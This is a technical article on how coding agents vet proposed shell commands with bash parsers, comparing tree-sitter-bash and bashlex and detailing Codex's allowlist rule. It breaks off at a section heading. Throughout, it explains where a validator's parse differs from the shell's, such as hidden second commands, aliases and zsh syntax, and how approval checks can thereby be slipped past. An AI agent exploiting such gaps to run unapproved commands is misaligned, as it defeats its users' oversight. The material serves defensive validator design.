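# Validating AI Agents' Shell Commands with Syntax Trees: tree-sitter-bash and bashlex

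## How a shell reads a command, and where an approval check comes in

A coding agent is a language model coupled to a program that lets it work on a software project by searching files, editing them and running tests. It does much of this work through a shell, the command interpreter of Unix-like systems, usually bash or zsh. The model writes a command such as `npm test` as plain text, and the agent passes that text to the shell. Most agents first check the command with a validator, a program that reads it and returns allow, ask or deny.

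Many validators parse the command text into a syntax tree, a nested structure that records which words belong to which command and how the commands connect. They often use tree-sitter-bash, a bash grammar for the general parsing library tree-sitter, or bashlex, a Python library that parses bash. The more closely the tree matches what the shell will do with the text, the more a person can rely on the resulting approvals.

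### From a line of text to running programs

The bash manual divides the shell's work into seven stages in GNU's *Shell Operation*, and the POSIX standard for Unix shells, which The Open Group (2024) publishes, gives nearly the same list. An ordinary line can serve to follow them:

`npm test && git log --oneline | head -5 > recent.txt`

The shell first reads the text from a file, the terminal, or a string that another program passes with the `-c` option. It then breaks the text into tokens, which are either words (`npm`, `test`, `git`) or operators (`&&`, `|`, `>`). An `&&` inside quotes is part of a word, so it doesn't join commands.

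The third step, parsing, groups the tokens. The smallest unit is the simple command, which GNU's *Simple Commands* describes as a sequence of words separated by blanks. The first word generally names the command and the rest are its arguments. Variable assignments may come before it, and redirections may accompany it. A pipeline is one or more commands separated by `|`, each sending its output to the next. GNU's *Lists of Commands* defines a list as one or more pipelines separated by `;`, `&`, `&&` or `||`. The example is therefore a list of two pipelines containing three simple commands: `npm test`, `git log --oneline`, and `head -5` with its redirection. Loops and conditionals are compound commands, which contain lists of their own, so commands can nest to any depth.

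The fourth stage is expansion, in which the shell replaces variables, filename patterns and similar forms with their values. The example has nothing to expand. In the fifth stage, the shell carries out redirections, which connect a command's input or output to a file or another descriptor. Here it opens `recent.txt`, sends the output of `head` there, and removes the operator and file name from the arguments. Each program then receives an argument vector, or argv, which is a list of strings starting with the program's own name. For the last command, this list is `["head", "-5"]`.

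The shell next has to find each command. A name that contains a slash refers directly to a file. For any other name, according to Oregon State University's *The Shell Command Language*, the shell takes the first match from, in order, special builtins, functions, regular builtins and the executable files in the directories listed in the variable `PATH`. (A builtin is a command implemented in the shell itself, such as `cd`.) The name `git` normally runs the program of that name, but if a shell function called `git` exists, the shell runs the function instead.

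In the last stage, the shell waits for the command to finish and collects its exit status, a number that is zero if the command succeeded. The shell runs the right-hand side of `&&` only if the left-hand side returns zero, so the example writes its file only if the tests pass.

With longer input, the stages overlap. When a shell parses its input as a program, POSIX requires it to execute each complete command before tokenizing the next. An early line can therefore change how the shell reads a later one, for instance by defining an alias, a shorthand that the shell replaces with its definition while reading tokens.

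A validator runs before the shell does any of this. It performs its own version of the first three stages on the complete text and then stops, so it has no expanded variables, open files or exit status to check.

### Allow, ask and deny

An agent that asked about every command would be safe in principle but tiresome to use, while one that never asked would run whatever the model wrote. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a November 2026 study of eight production coding agents, points out that untrusted repository files, build logs and issue trackers can all steer the commands an agent proposes. Rules are a compromise between always asking and never asking. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's coding agent, Codex, has rules so that it does not treat all shell commands as equally safe. Common harmless commands run without approval, and specific dangerous ones need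 approval or do not run at all.

Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish what an agent can touch from when it must ask. The operating system limits the agent's file and network access through a sandbox, while approval rules determine when it must ask the user. The slides treat prompt fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them, as a problem with approvals. The two controls can interact. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so a mistaken rule removes both protections for that command.

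The three answers mean much the same thing across agents, though their names differ slightly. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an allow rule lets a command run without manual approval, an ask rule always triggers a confirmation request, and a deny rule blocks the command. OpenAI's *Rules*, the reference page for Codex, lists them as allow, prompt and forbidden. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, reports the settings ALWAYS, ASK and NEVER in Mistral Vibe.

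The products differ more in how they resolve conflicts between rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so an allow rule can never make an exception to a deny rule. Codex gets the same result by applying the most restrictive matching rule. Barbaste and colleagues report that OpenCode, an open-source agent, applies the last matching rule. If a user denies `git push *` and then, further down, allows `git push origin docs`, the first two policies would refuse that push and OpenCode's would approve it.

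### Why the raw text is the wrong thing to match

The simplest validator compares each rule with the raw command text. This works for single commands but fails when the model joins several together, as it often does. For example, `npm test && git status` runs the test suite and then reports the state of the repository.

If the user has allowed any text that begins with `npm test`, a prefix rule approves the whole joined line, including a command for which the user never wrote a rule. `git status` is harmless, but the same rule would have approved `git push` in its place. A deny rule for text beginning with `git push` would not have blocked it, because the line begins with `npm`. Requiring an exact match prevents this, but the joined line then matches neither `npm test` nor `git status`, so the user gets a prompt even if both commands are on the allow list.

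Splitting the text at every `&&` fails on a line such as `git commit -m "fix lint && tests"`, where the `&&` is part of a quoted string and doesn't separate two commands. To split correctly, the validator has to parse the line, keeping track of quoting and nesting.

A parser turns the example into a tree with two branches:

```
list (&&)
├── command   npm test      →  ["npm", "test"]
└── command   git status    →  ["git", "status"]
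```

The validator now checks each simple command separately and applies the strictest result to the whole line. If rules allow both commands, the line runs. If no rule covers `git status`, a validator that asks by default prompts for approval. If a rule denies either command, nothing on the line runs. Both commands need approval even though the second may never run, because the test result isn't available when the validator checks the line.

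Claude Code's documentation has an example with the same pair in the other order. When a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule only for `npm test`, because it already treats `git status` as read-only. The rule then applies to `npm test` whatever comes before the `&&`.

Once the commands are separated, a rule can be compared with each command's text or with its list of arguments. Claude Code compares text. According to its documentation, the rule `ls*`, with no space before the asterisk, also matches `lsof`, an unrelated program. Codex compares argument lists, so its pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches only if the first three arguments are exactly those strings. This avoids matching a program just because its name starts with the same letters, but it also misses the same request when an option comes before `view`.

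Text-based checks also produce needless prompts, which can lead users to turn off most of the checking. The documentation of runok, an open-source validator built on tree-sitter-bash, lists cases in which Claude Code asked for confirmation even though the commands matched allow rules. One was a `git log` command with a comment on the line above it. Another combined `git log`, `echo` and `git status`, and triggered a warning about quoted characters in flag names. The blog post *Stop asking me* (2026) describes a prompt for a chain of `cd`, two `git` commands and `head`, although allow rules covered each command. After trying different rule syntaxes for a week, its author allowed every bash command except those on a short deny list.

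Neither account is strong evidence about the current product. One comes from a tool promoted as a remedy, the other from a single user in March 2026, and Anthropic's documentation now describes per-command checking. The blog post may also be wrong about the cause. Claude Code deliberately prompts for some combinations of `cd` and `git`, even when each part is read-only, because running `git` in a new directory can execute that directory's hooks, which are scripts stored with the repository. The post does reliably show that a validator that interrupts too often can lead a user to switch it off for nearly everything.

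### One text, two readings

Parsing repairs the matching problem and introduces another. Once the validator has built its tree and approved the commands in it, the usual design throws the tree away and passes the original text to a shell, which reads it again from the beginning. Li calls this a parse-then-shell gate. For a command text *s*, the decision is

*decision(s)* = *rules*(*parse*(*s*)),

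where *parse* is the validator's own parser and *rules* returns allow, ask or deny. On allow, the gate sends *s* to the shell, and *parse*(*s*) plays no further part. (Li's definition also includes the sandbox settings under which the shell runs, because some gates choose them as part of the decision.) The approval thus concerns one object and the execution another. They coincide only as long as the validator's parser divides the text into the same commands and words as the shell does. Where the two divide it differently there is a parse disagreement, and the validator may have approved something other than what runs.

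All eight agents in Li's study share this design. Seven (Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Cline and Continue) start bash or `sh` as a child process, while Roo Code sends the text to the shell in its terminal. Five parse with tree-sitter, and the others use a tokenizer library, regular expressions or a hand-written parser. In every case, the approval check and the shell therefore read the command with different software, and a better parser reduces the differences between their readings but doesn't eliminate them. Even if the two agree on every word, the check may not establish what the command will do, because the shell still has to expand the words and the program that receives them may do more than its name suggests.

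Validators need a policy for commands they cannot resolve. Failing closed means withholding automatic approval whenever the validator cannot establish what a command is. Escalating means also referring the command to a person. Claude Code does both when it cannot fully parse a command, asking for approval and not treating the command as read-only. It always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters, because they exceed what its analysis covers. A validator can also fail closed by refusing outright. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that denies a command if parsing fails and the text also contains strong signs of high risk.

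Asking for approval only works if someone is there to answer. In unattended runs, the agent must either allow or reject a command that would normally require approval, and that choice determines whether the rule protects anything. Barbaste and colleagues examined releases from July 2026 and found that OpenCode rejected all such commands in unattended runs. Li reports that a November build allowed them. Both may be right, since they studied different versions, but a user who relied on the earlier version rejecting these commands would have been badly surprised when the later one ran them.

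Li found 171 distinct security advisories, published from July 2025 to October 2026, about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 113 concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the other 58 concern ten other products, including Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. An advisory records a disclosed flaw, which may not have led to an attack. A project accumulates more advisories when it draws many outside researchers and publishes every fix, so OpenClaw's two-thirds share is weak evidence that its validator is worse than the rest. The total covers approval flaws of every kind, not only parsing errors.

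Developers and researchers have taken four approaches to using a validator's syntax tree. Codex splits a script into separate commands only when it consists of plain words and a few joining operators, and treats anything more complex as a single command. Claude Code and runok apply rules to commands throughout the tree, including some nested inside other commands. Liu and colleagues use the bashlex tree as one source of evidence for a risk score, which determines whether a command is allowed, triggers a warning or is blocked. Li's prototype, ShellPlan, compiles the text once into a plan, checks the plan and runs it without giving the text to a shell, which removes the second reading.

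## How tree-sitter-bash and bashlex parse, and how much of bash and zsh they cover

Tree-sitter-bash and bashlex both turn command text into a syntax tree without running anything. Tree-sitter-bash uses a new description of bash written for a general parsing library, so it can differ from bash wherever its developers overlooked something. Bashlex is a Python translation of the parser inside GNU Bash, the standard bash program. It follows bash closely in the parts that have been translated, but it lacks the rest and reflects the version of bash that existed at the time.

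### A grammar built for text editors

Tree-sitter parses many programming languages in the same way. Its manual describes four kinds of object: a language, which defines how to parse one programming language; a parser, which applies that definition to source code; a tree, which represents the whole source file; and a node, which is one part of the tree. A validator loads the bash language into a parser, parses the proposed command and walks through the nodes. Each node records its start and end positions, so the validator can recover the exact text it covers.

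Developers write a Tree-sitter grammar as a set of rules in JavaScript, which Tree-sitter compiles into a parser in C. According to Tree-sitter's guide to writing grammars, the smallest units in a rule are strings and regular expressions, and rules refer to one another by name. Debian counts 1,083 lines of JavaScript and 352,182 lines of C in the package for tree-sitter-bash 0.25.1, and most of the C is presumably generated. Anyone reviewing what the parser accepts will therefore read the grammar rather than the C.

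The result is a generalized LR parser. An ordinary LR parser reads tokens from left to right and keeps the pieces it has recognized on a stack. At each token, it looks up in a table whether to add the token to the stack or combine the topmost pieces into a larger one, for instance combining two commands and the `|` between them into a pipeline. This works as long as the table holds a single action for each situation.

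Shell syntax sometimes allows two interpretations of the same text. For example, `((` usually opens an arithmetic expression, but it can also open one subshell inside another (a subshell is a group of commands in parentheses that runs in a copy of the shell). A parser has to read further to tell which. A generalized LR parser can follow both possibilities and drop the one that fails. If both survive, it picks one using priorities in the grammar.

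Other parts of bash don't fit such rules at all. A here-document, for example, gives a command several lines of text as its input:

```
cat <<EOF
first line
second line
EOF
```

The person writing the command chooses the end marker, here `EOF`, so the parser has to store that word and compare it with every line that follows. Grammar rules of this type cannot do that, so tree-sitter-bash uses a scanner, hand-written C code that the generated parser calls for certain tokens.

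Tree-sitter-bash's parsing of here-documents has needed repeated fixes. Tree-sitter's commit history lists five changes between October 2018 and May 2019, covering quoted markers, escaped variables, indented end markers, here-documents followed by a pipe or redirection, and markers that contain spaces. The version 0.23.0 notes in openSUSE's *File tree-sitter-bash.changes of Package tree-sitter-bash* list two more fixes, both for empty markers.

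Two of those five changes addressed bug reports from the shell-script package of Atom, GitHub's text editor. Editors use the tree to highlight code, fold blocks and select expressions, and they parse again after nearly every keystroke. Tree-sitter supports this by letting a program edit an existing tree and reuse it for the new text. A parsing mistake that shows a word in the wrong color in an editor can make a validator approve a command it should reject. Few of the people who reported bugs in those years had validators in mind.

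The tree-sitter-bash README lists the bash manual page, the POSIX specification and a shell parser written in Go as references for developers. It doesn't list bash's own parser, so how closely tree-sitter-bash matches bash depends on how carefully its developers read the documentation, and on tests and bug reports since.

### Named nodes, anonymous nodes and the list of types

A named node comes from a named rule of the grammar, such as `command`, `pipeline` or `word`. An anonymous node stands for literal text inside a rule, such as `|` or `&&`. Many tools read only the named nodes because these carry most of the structure. A validator that checks the order and conditions of execution needs both kinds, since `npm test && git status` and `npm test || git status` have identical named nodes and differ only in the anonymous operator node.

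The developers publish the complete list of node types with the grammar. Tree-sitter's *Crate tree_sitter_bash*, the reference page for the Rust package, documents it as a constant called `NODE_TYPES`. Developers writing a validator can use this list to decide in advance how to handle each type. The Rust library *bash-ast*, whose intended uses include permission checks, converts every named type on the list into a typed equivalent. It returns an error for an unknown type instead of dropping the node.

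This strictness is useful because the trees change between versions. The node for a command's name has no children in the project's early test files, but it contains a `word` node in Tree-sitter's test file for 0.25.1. Code written for one shape may not find the program's name in the other, so developers should pin the grammar's version and rerun the validator's tests before changing versions.

The 0.25.1 tests also contain a command that begins with two variable assignments, both of which are inside the `command` node, before the command's name. A validator that treats the first child of every `command` node as the program would misidentify the program here, although it would work on `npm test` and most other lines.

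### What the parser returns for broken text

Tree-sitter produces a tree even from incomplete code, because editors have to parse lines that are often unfinished while someone is typing. It wraps text that fits no grammar rule in an ERROR node and continues parsing. When a single token seems to be missing, such as a closing quotation mark, it may instead insert an empty node marked MISSING. Either repair sets a has-error flag on the enclosing nodes, up to the root.

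The parsing function returns a tree in all these cases, so the standard example on the Rust package's page separately checks that the root has no error. Codex does not split a script that fails this check. The check detects both ERROR and MISSING nodes. Searching for ERROR nodes alone is not enough, because a tree can contain a MISSING node and no ERROR node. Tree-sitter's query language could not search for MISSING nodes until version 0.25.0, according to openSUSE's change notes for the library.

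An unset has-error flag means that the text fits the grammar, but bash may still parse it differently. In one of tree-sitter-bash's own tests, for example, the expected tree for `echo 1 \ 2 \ 3` has three arguments of type `number`. In bash, a backslash makes the following space part of the word, so `echo` receives `1` and then two arguments that each begin with a space. This difference doesn't matter to an editor and is harmless with `echo`, but the has-error flag doesn't detect such differences.

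### A translation of bash's own parser

The README of *bashlex* describes it as a Python port of GNU Bash's internal parser, mostly transliterated from C. Unlike the original, it executes nothing, is reentrant (one parse can begin before another has finished), and produces a complete tree. Its author wrote it for explainshell, a website that explains the parts of a command line, because the site needed a parser for nested constructs.

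The code is easy to compare with the original. Comments give line numbers in bash's source, and the README names the bash commit that the author translated. The README also has instructions for running that version of bash in a debugger and lists the functions to stop at, so someone who suspects a mistake can trace the same input through both programs.

The bashlex README compares the library's tokenizer with `shlex`, the Python standard library's tool for splitting shell text, on the line `cat <(echo "a $(echo b)") | tee`. The `<(...)` form is process substitution, which runs a command and lets another program read its output as if it were a file. bashlex returns four tokens: `cat`, the whole substitution, `|` and `tee`. `shlex` splits the substitution in two and removes the inner quotation marks, so a validator that relied on `shlex` would check words that bash never produces.

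Unlike the tokenizer's output, the tree has separate nodes for commands nested inside words. For `true && cat <(echo $(echo foo))`, the README shows a list of two commands and the operator between them. The argument of `cat` is a single word containing a node for the first `echo`, whose argument is also a single word, containing a node for the second `echo`. A validator can reach every nested command by descending through the words.

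When bashlex cannot parse text, it raises a Python exception and returns no tree. Text that breaks the grammar causes a parsing error, while a construct that bashlex recognizes but does not implement causes a `NotImplementedError`. This suits a validator because an unhandled exception stops the program, whereas a program that uses tree-sitter without checking the error flag continues with a damaged tree.

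According to its README, bashlex treats the more complicated forms of variable expansion as literal text, such as `${parameter#word}`, which removes a prefix from a variable's value. The parser raises no exception for these forms and creates no child nodes for them, so a word without children may still contain something for the shell to expand. A validator therefore has to check the text of each word as well as its place in the tree.

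### One command in both trees

The following line runs a project's tests, saves error messages in a file and searches the remaining output for failures:

`npm test 2> errors.txt | grep FAIL`

In tree-sitter-bash the tree looks like this, with anonymous nodes in quotation marks:

```
program
└── pipeline
    ├── redirected_statement
    │   ├── command
    │   │   ├── command_name
    │   │   │   └── word             npm
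    │   │   └── word                 test
    │   └── file_redirect
    │       ├── file_descriptor      2
    │       ├── ">"
    │       └── word                 errors.txt
    ├── "|"
    └── command
        ├── command_name
        │   └── word                 grep
        └── word                     FAIL
```

In bashlex it is flatter:

```
PipelineNode
├── CommandNode
│   ├── WordNode                     npm
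│   ├── WordNode                     test
│   └── RedirectNode                 2 > errors.txt
├── PipeNode                         |
└── CommandNode
    ├── WordNode                     grep
    └── WordNode                     FAIL
```

Both trees contain the same two commands with the same words, so a rule for `npm test` and another for `grep` would work with either. Bashlex makes the redirection part of the command, while tree-sitter-bash puts it beside the command, inside a larger node that encloses both. With tree-sitter-bash, a validator that reads only `command` nodes would find `npm test` and `grep FAIL` but miss the file that the line writes to.

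The bashlex tree also has no separate node for a command's name, so the validator has to find it by taking the first word that isn't an assignment or part of a redirection.

### Coverage by construct

Neither project's README includes a complete list of the bash features it supports. For tree-sitter-bash, the node types, test files and commit history give a reasonable idea of what it supports, and Sitting Duck's *Bash Node Types*, from the documentation of a code-analysis tool, explains what many of the types represent. For bashlex, the main evidence is the README's short list of unsupported features. The developers of Parable, a competing parser, call bashlex incomplete and report failures that the README doesn't mention. They have an interest in the comparison, so the table names them wherever an entry relies on their claims.

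| Construct | Example | tree-sitter-bash | bashlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionals and loops | `for f in *.py; do wc -l "$f"; done` | Has types for `if`, `for`, `while` and `until`, and for loops with a counter | README names no gap |
| `case` | `case $1 in test) npm test ;; esac` | Has `case_statement`; fallthrough between branches since May 2020 | README names no gap |
| Extended tests | `[[ -f package.json ]]` | Supports them; developers reworked the rules in May 2018 | README names no gap |
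| Arithmetic | `echo $((n + 1))` | Has double-parenthesis expressions since October 2018 and the `a ? b : c` form since May 2020 | No support, according to the README |
| Here-documents | `cat <<EOF` | Supports them through the scanner; the 0.23.0 notes list fixes | Disputed: README names no gap, Parable reports failures |
| Process substitution | `diff <(sort a.txt) <(sort b.txt)` | Has `process_substitution` | Supports it; the README prints a tree |
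| Arrays | `files=(a.txt b.txt)` | Has types for arrays and their subscripts | Parable reports failures |
| Extended patterns | `ls !(dist)` | Has a pattern type, `extglob_pattern`; support may depend on where the pattern stands | README names no gap |
| Command substitution without a subshell (bash 5.3) | `echo ${ date; }` | Unclear for 0.25.1 | Latest release is older than the feature |

The dates for tree-sitter-bash come from Tree-sitter's commit history, except the date for the double-parenthesis rule, which comes from Tree-sitter's file listing for October 2018. Each date marks when a form first worked, but a later bug may still affect that form.

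The entry "README names no gap" is weak evidence of support. Because bashlex is a translation of bash's parser, it can contain bash's rule for a construct but lack the code to build a node for it, in which case it raises an exception. Someone choosing bashlex should test each construct their agent commonly produces on the exact version they plan to use. If the validator fails closed, an exception leads to an approval prompt, so poor coverage in bashlex is mostly an inconvenience. A gap in tree-sitter-bash can also produce a plausible but wrong tree.

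Bash 5.3, released in July 2025, added two forms of command substitution. The familiar `$(date)` runs its command in a subshell, whereas the new `${ date; }` runs it in the current shell. A variant that begins with `${|` takes its result from a variable. Both new forms start with `${`, as does an ordinary variable such as `${HOME}`, so it is safer to treat them as unrecognized until a team has tested how its parser labels them.

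Debian's listing of the tree-sitter-bash 0.25.1 source includes a 23,847-byte file called `known-failures.txt` and, next to it, a script named `parse-examples`. The names suggest that each line of the file identifies one example file that the grammar cannot parse. If so, there are probably several hundred. Since March 2018, the project has tested the grammar on scripts from bash-it, a collection of bash customizations. Such scripts are more intricate than most of what agents write, so a validator would meet parse failures less often than the list suggests.

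Parable's developers say that tree-sitter-bash has many open parsing bugs. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, counted 35 open issues for it in February 2025, including requests and questions as well as bugs. The developers claim that Parable, their own library, parses bash exactly as bash does, though they also say they are still removing theoretical differences. They compare Parable's output with the tree that bash itself builds, which is a good method whether or not the claim is true, because bash is the program that will run the command.

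### How actively people maintain them

The tree-sitter-bash repository dates from July 2017. Piwheels' *tree-sitter-bash*, a package listing for the Raspberry Pi, shows four Python releases in 2024 and two in 2025. As of August 2026, the latest release listed there is 0.25.1, from 2 December 2025, which Debian was still packaging on 14 June 2026. The project is active, but a new version may not change what the grammar accepts. According to openSUSE's notes, versions 0.23.1 to 0.23.3 changed only the language bindings and the publishing process.

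piwheels' *bashlex* lists sixteen releases since September 2014. The latest as of March 2026 was 0.18, released on 18 January 2023. The bash code that bashlex ports is probably about as old as the first release. Everyday syntax such as pipes, quotes and lists has hardly changed since then, so the port's age matters little for commands like `npm test && git status`, but someone would have to port newer syntax by hand.

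Tree-sitter-bash has bindings for C, Go, Node, Python, Rust and Swift and is under the permissive MIT license. Bashlex works only in Python and, like bash itself, is under the GNU General Public License, version 3 or later. Companies that distribute closed-source programs usually avoid including code under that license.

Tree-sitter-bash has had serious errors despite regular releases. Li found a defect that caused Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI to miss a second command, and disclosed it on 22 November 2026 under a 90-day embargo. The version of Mistral Vibe that Li tested used tree-sitter-bash 0.25.1, and no later release is known to fix the defect. Validators that depend on 0.25.1 are probably affected.

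### What changes when the shell is zsh

Zsh shares most of its everyday syntax with bash. For example, `npm test && git status` means the same in both. Apple made zsh the default shell on macOS in 2019, so an agent that runs commands through the user's shell will often use zsh there.

Brunsfeld and Qureshi's *tree-sitter-bash* does not list zsh among the files its bash grammar is meant for. The list in version 0.23.2, from November 2024, contains `sh` and `bash` files, bash's startup files and two formats for building software packages. It also includes scripts whose first line names `sh`, `bash` or `dash`, a small POSIX shell. Four zsh features show what the grammar leaves out.

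In zsh, glob qualifiers are conditions in parentheses after a filename pattern. For example, `ls *(.)` lists regular files but not directories. In bash, the same characters form a pattern for names made up entirely of dots if extended patterns are on, and cause a syntax error if they are off. An early change to the grammar, in February 2018, was based on the observation that parentheses never seem to appear in unquoted words, which was reasonable for bash at the time but is wrong for zsh.

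Zsh parameter flags are letters in parentheses inside a variable expansion. `${(f)changed}` splits the value of `changed` at line breaks, which is useful when the variable holds a list of files from `git`. Bash rejects this expression.

Bash and zsh split unquoted variables differently, even though the syntax is the same. Suppose the variable `files` holds `a.txt b.txt`, and the agent proposes `wc -l $files`. Bash splits the value at the space and gives `wc` two file names. Zsh, with its default settings, gives it one name that contains a space. The line would have the same syntax tree in both shells, so a validator that assumes one shell's splitting will get the arguments wrong if the command runs in the other.

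Global aliases can change the structure of a line. Zsh expands an ordinary alias only where a command name can stand, but it expands a global alias anywhere. Some users define `L` as `| less`, so `git log L` shows the history one page at a time. The bash grammar parses `L` as an argument of `git log`, while zsh runs a pipeline of two commands.

Qualifiers and flags will often produce an error in the tree, which leads to an unnecessary prompt. Word splitting and global aliases leave a tree with no visible error. The danger from global aliases is small, because most people define them in `.zshrc`, which zsh reads only in interactive sessions. But zsh reads another startup file, `.zshenv`, in nearly every session, and a validator that checks only the command text has no access to the contents of either file.

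The community project tree-sitter-zsh offers a separate grammar, but coding agents have mostly stayed with the bash one. In Codex's source code, the function that extracts a script accepts bash, zsh and `sh` and passes all three to tree-sitter-bash. One of its tests checks this with `ls` in zsh. Li's description of Codex 0.171.0, from November 2026, still lists tree-sitter as the parser but doesn't discuss zsh separately. Codex's restriction to plain words rules out qualifiers, flags and variables, but not global aliases, which look like plain words.

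### Why no fixed grammar can match a shell exactly

Better grammars would close many of these gaps but not all, because how a shell reads text depends on its current state. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) presents Smoosh, a mathematical model of the POSIX shell that can also run as a shell. Its state includes the variables, functions and working directory, as well as the active options and a table of aliases.

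Aliases and shell options both affect parsing. An alias such as `gs` for `git status` can change which program a later line runs, and an alias for a fragment of syntax, as in the zsh example, can change which commands the line contains. Bash accepts `ls !(dist)`, which lists everything except `dist`, only if the `extglob` option was on when it read the line. Otherwise it reports a syntax error.

A validator computes *parse*(*s*) from the command text *s* alone. The shell in effect computes *parse*(*s*, σ), where σ is its state at that moment. Whenever two states σ₁ and σ₂ exist for which

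*parse*(*s*, σ₁) ≠ *parse*(*s*, σ₂),

a function of *s* alone must be wrong in at least one of them. The alias `gs` already provides such a pair, since the line runs `git status` in a shell that has the alias and looks for a program called `gs` in a shell that doesn't.

Tracking the state while parsing helps only in simple cases. A validator could record an `alias` command on the first line of a script and apply it to the second. But a script can also define an alias conditionally, such as when a certain file exists or the tests pass, and the validator would then need the results of commands that haven't run. In general, the only way to find out how the shell will parse the later lines is to execute the earlier ones.

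Greenberg and Blatt count 70 places relevant to the shell where the POSIX standard calls a behavior unspecified and 17 where it calls one undefined. Two shells can both follow the standard and still disagree in these places, so a grammar has to follow one particular shell there. Smoosh uses the parser from dash, and the only bug that one test suite found in Smoosh came from that parser.

This problem is narrower for an agent's commands. Most agents start bash non-interactively, where it normally doesn't expand aliases, so a command name usually means what it appears to mean. An agent's developers can make this more reliable by starting the shell with fixed options and without the user's startup files, so that the validator knows the state σ before the first line runs. They can then require a person to approve commands that change the state, such as `alias` and `shopt`, which sets bash's options.

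## The case for approving only a small set of syntax

An agent can run tests, search files and inspect a repository's history using only a small part of bash's syntax. The validators in Codex and Claude Code therefore accept only listed syntax. A command containing anything else doesn't get automatic approval, even if it is harmless.

Gaps in a list of accepted syntax are easier to notice than gaps in a list of refused syntax. Suppose a developer forgets about process substitution. A validator that accepts only listed syntax would prompt the user about every command that contains it, and users would complain. If the validator instead refused only listed syntax, it would approve those commands without a prompt, and the gap could go unnoticed until one of them did damage.

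A list of dangerous constructs also misses syntax added after it was written. Bash 5.3 introduced `${ date; }` in 2025, so a list written in 2024 would not include it. A list of accepted constructs excludes the new form without being updated, provided that the grammar gives it its own node type or reports an error.

A short list also leaves fewer ways for the validator's parser and the shell to interpret a command differently. Tree-sitter-bash has needed many fixes for here-documents, but a validator that rejects here-documents doesn't depend on those fixes. If a command contains no variables or substitutions, the shell has little to expand, so the words in the tree are nearly the same as the ones the program will receive.

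### The rule

For a command text *s*, let *T* = *parse*(*s*) be its syntax tree and *A* the set of accepted node types. The validator approves *s* automatically only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. *T* contains no error.
2. For every node *n* in *T*, *type*(*n*) ∈ *A*.
3. For every simple command *c* in *T*, *rules*(*argv*(*c*)) = allow.

The second condition applies at every depth, so a single command substitution inside a quoted argument disqualifies the whole line. It also has to cover anonymous nodes, because these hold the operators. For the third condition, the validator must be able to work out each argument list as fixed strings without running anything. If it can't, the condition fails. (A tree with no commands meets the third condition trivially, so an implementation should also require at least one.)

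The rule decides only which commands run without a person's approval. A command that fails a condition normally goes to a person, who may well approve it.

### Codex's algorithm

In Codex's source code, OpenAI (2025) implements the syntactic part of this rule in one short Rust file.

**Recognizing a shell invocation.** Codex represents a proposed command as a list of arguments. A command that runs shell text has three strings, such as `["bash", "-lc", "npm test"]`. Codex looks for a script inside the list only if it has exactly three strings, the first names bash, zsh or `sh`, and the second is `-c` or `-lc`. The `l` starts a login shell, which reads the user's profile files first.

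Codex parses the third string with tree-sitter-bash and stops if the root of the tree has its error flag set. If the function stops at this or any later step, it returns no list of commands.

**Checking the nodes.** The code then visits every node in the tree. It accepts eleven named types:

| Role | Accepted types |
|---|---|
| Structure | `program`, `list`, `pipeline` |
| Commands | `command`, `command_name` |
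| Words | `word`, `number`, `string`, `string_content`, `raw_string`, `concatenation` |

A `string` is text in double quotation marks, and a `raw_string` is text in single ones. A `concatenation` is a word made of adjoining pieces, such as `-g"*.py"`. Among anonymous nodes, the code accepts the operators `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`, both kinds of quotation mark, and tokens made only of whitespace. It stops the check if it finds a parenthesis, a redirection operator or a single `&`.

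The list has no `comment` type, so Codex doesn't split a script that has a comment above a `git log` command.

Each approved node type covers everything the grammar assigns to it, which can be more than the developers intended. OpenAI lists wildcard patterns among the features that prevent Codex from splitting a script. But Codex's source code doesn't check for wildcard characters separately, so how Codex treats `ls *.py` depends on whether tree-sitter-bash labels `*.py` as a plain `word`.

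For each `command` node, Codex builds the argument list. It copies plain words and numbers, removes the outer quotation marks from strings, and joins the pieces of a concatenation, so `-g"*.py"` becomes `-g*.py`. The program's name has to be a plain `word`, so Codex rejects `"git" status` at this step because the name is in quotation marks, even though the line passed the previous step by containing only node types on the list.

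The strings Codex extracts aren't always identical to what the program receives. Codex removes the outer quotation marks but doesn't process backslashes inside them. If a commit message contains `\"`, the extracted string keeps a backslash that bash would remove. This doesn't affect a rule for `git commit`, but it shows that even this small subset requires Codex to imitate some of what the shell does.

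Codex tests each command's argument list separately. Its safe-command check compares the list with a built-in set of trusted programs, and Codex also compares it with the user's own rules. The set's first group consisted of `cat`, `cd`, `echo`, `grep`, `head`, `ls`, `pwd`, `tail`, `wc` and `which` until July 2025, when OpenAI's *fix* added `true`, `false` and `nl`, a tool that numbers lines.

### Two commands under the Codex rule

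The following command searches a project for mentions of `Cargo.toml`, the file that describes a Rust package:

`grep -R "Cargo.toml" -n || true`

`grep` returns a nonzero exit status when it finds nothing. The `|| true` at the end makes the line succeed anyway, so the agent doesn't mistake an empty search for a failure. Tree-sitter-bash produces this tree:

```
program
└── list
    ├── command
    │   ├── command_name
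    │   │   └── word               grep
    │   ├── word                   -R
    │   ├── string
    │   │   └── string_content     Cargo.toml
    │   └── word                   -n
    ├── "||"
    └── command
        └── command_name
            └── word               true
```

The tree has no error, the table above lists all its named types, and `||` is an accepted operator. Codex extracts `["grep", "-R", "Cargo.toml", "-n"]` and `["true"]`. Both programs are in the trusted set, so Codex runs the line without a prompt.

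An equally harmless command fails:

`npm test && git log --oneline | head -5 > recent.txt`

The text parses without error, but the redirection adds nodes of type `redirected_statement` and `file_redirect`. Neither is on the list, so Codex stops before it extracts any words. It then treats the whole line as the single command `["bash", "-lc", "<the script>"]`. Any rules the user has set to allow `npm test`, `git log` and `head` don't match, because the first string is now `bash`.

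Allowing `["bash", "-lc"]` as a fix would approve every script that Codex can't split, which defeats the purpose of the list.

### How Codex's list has grown

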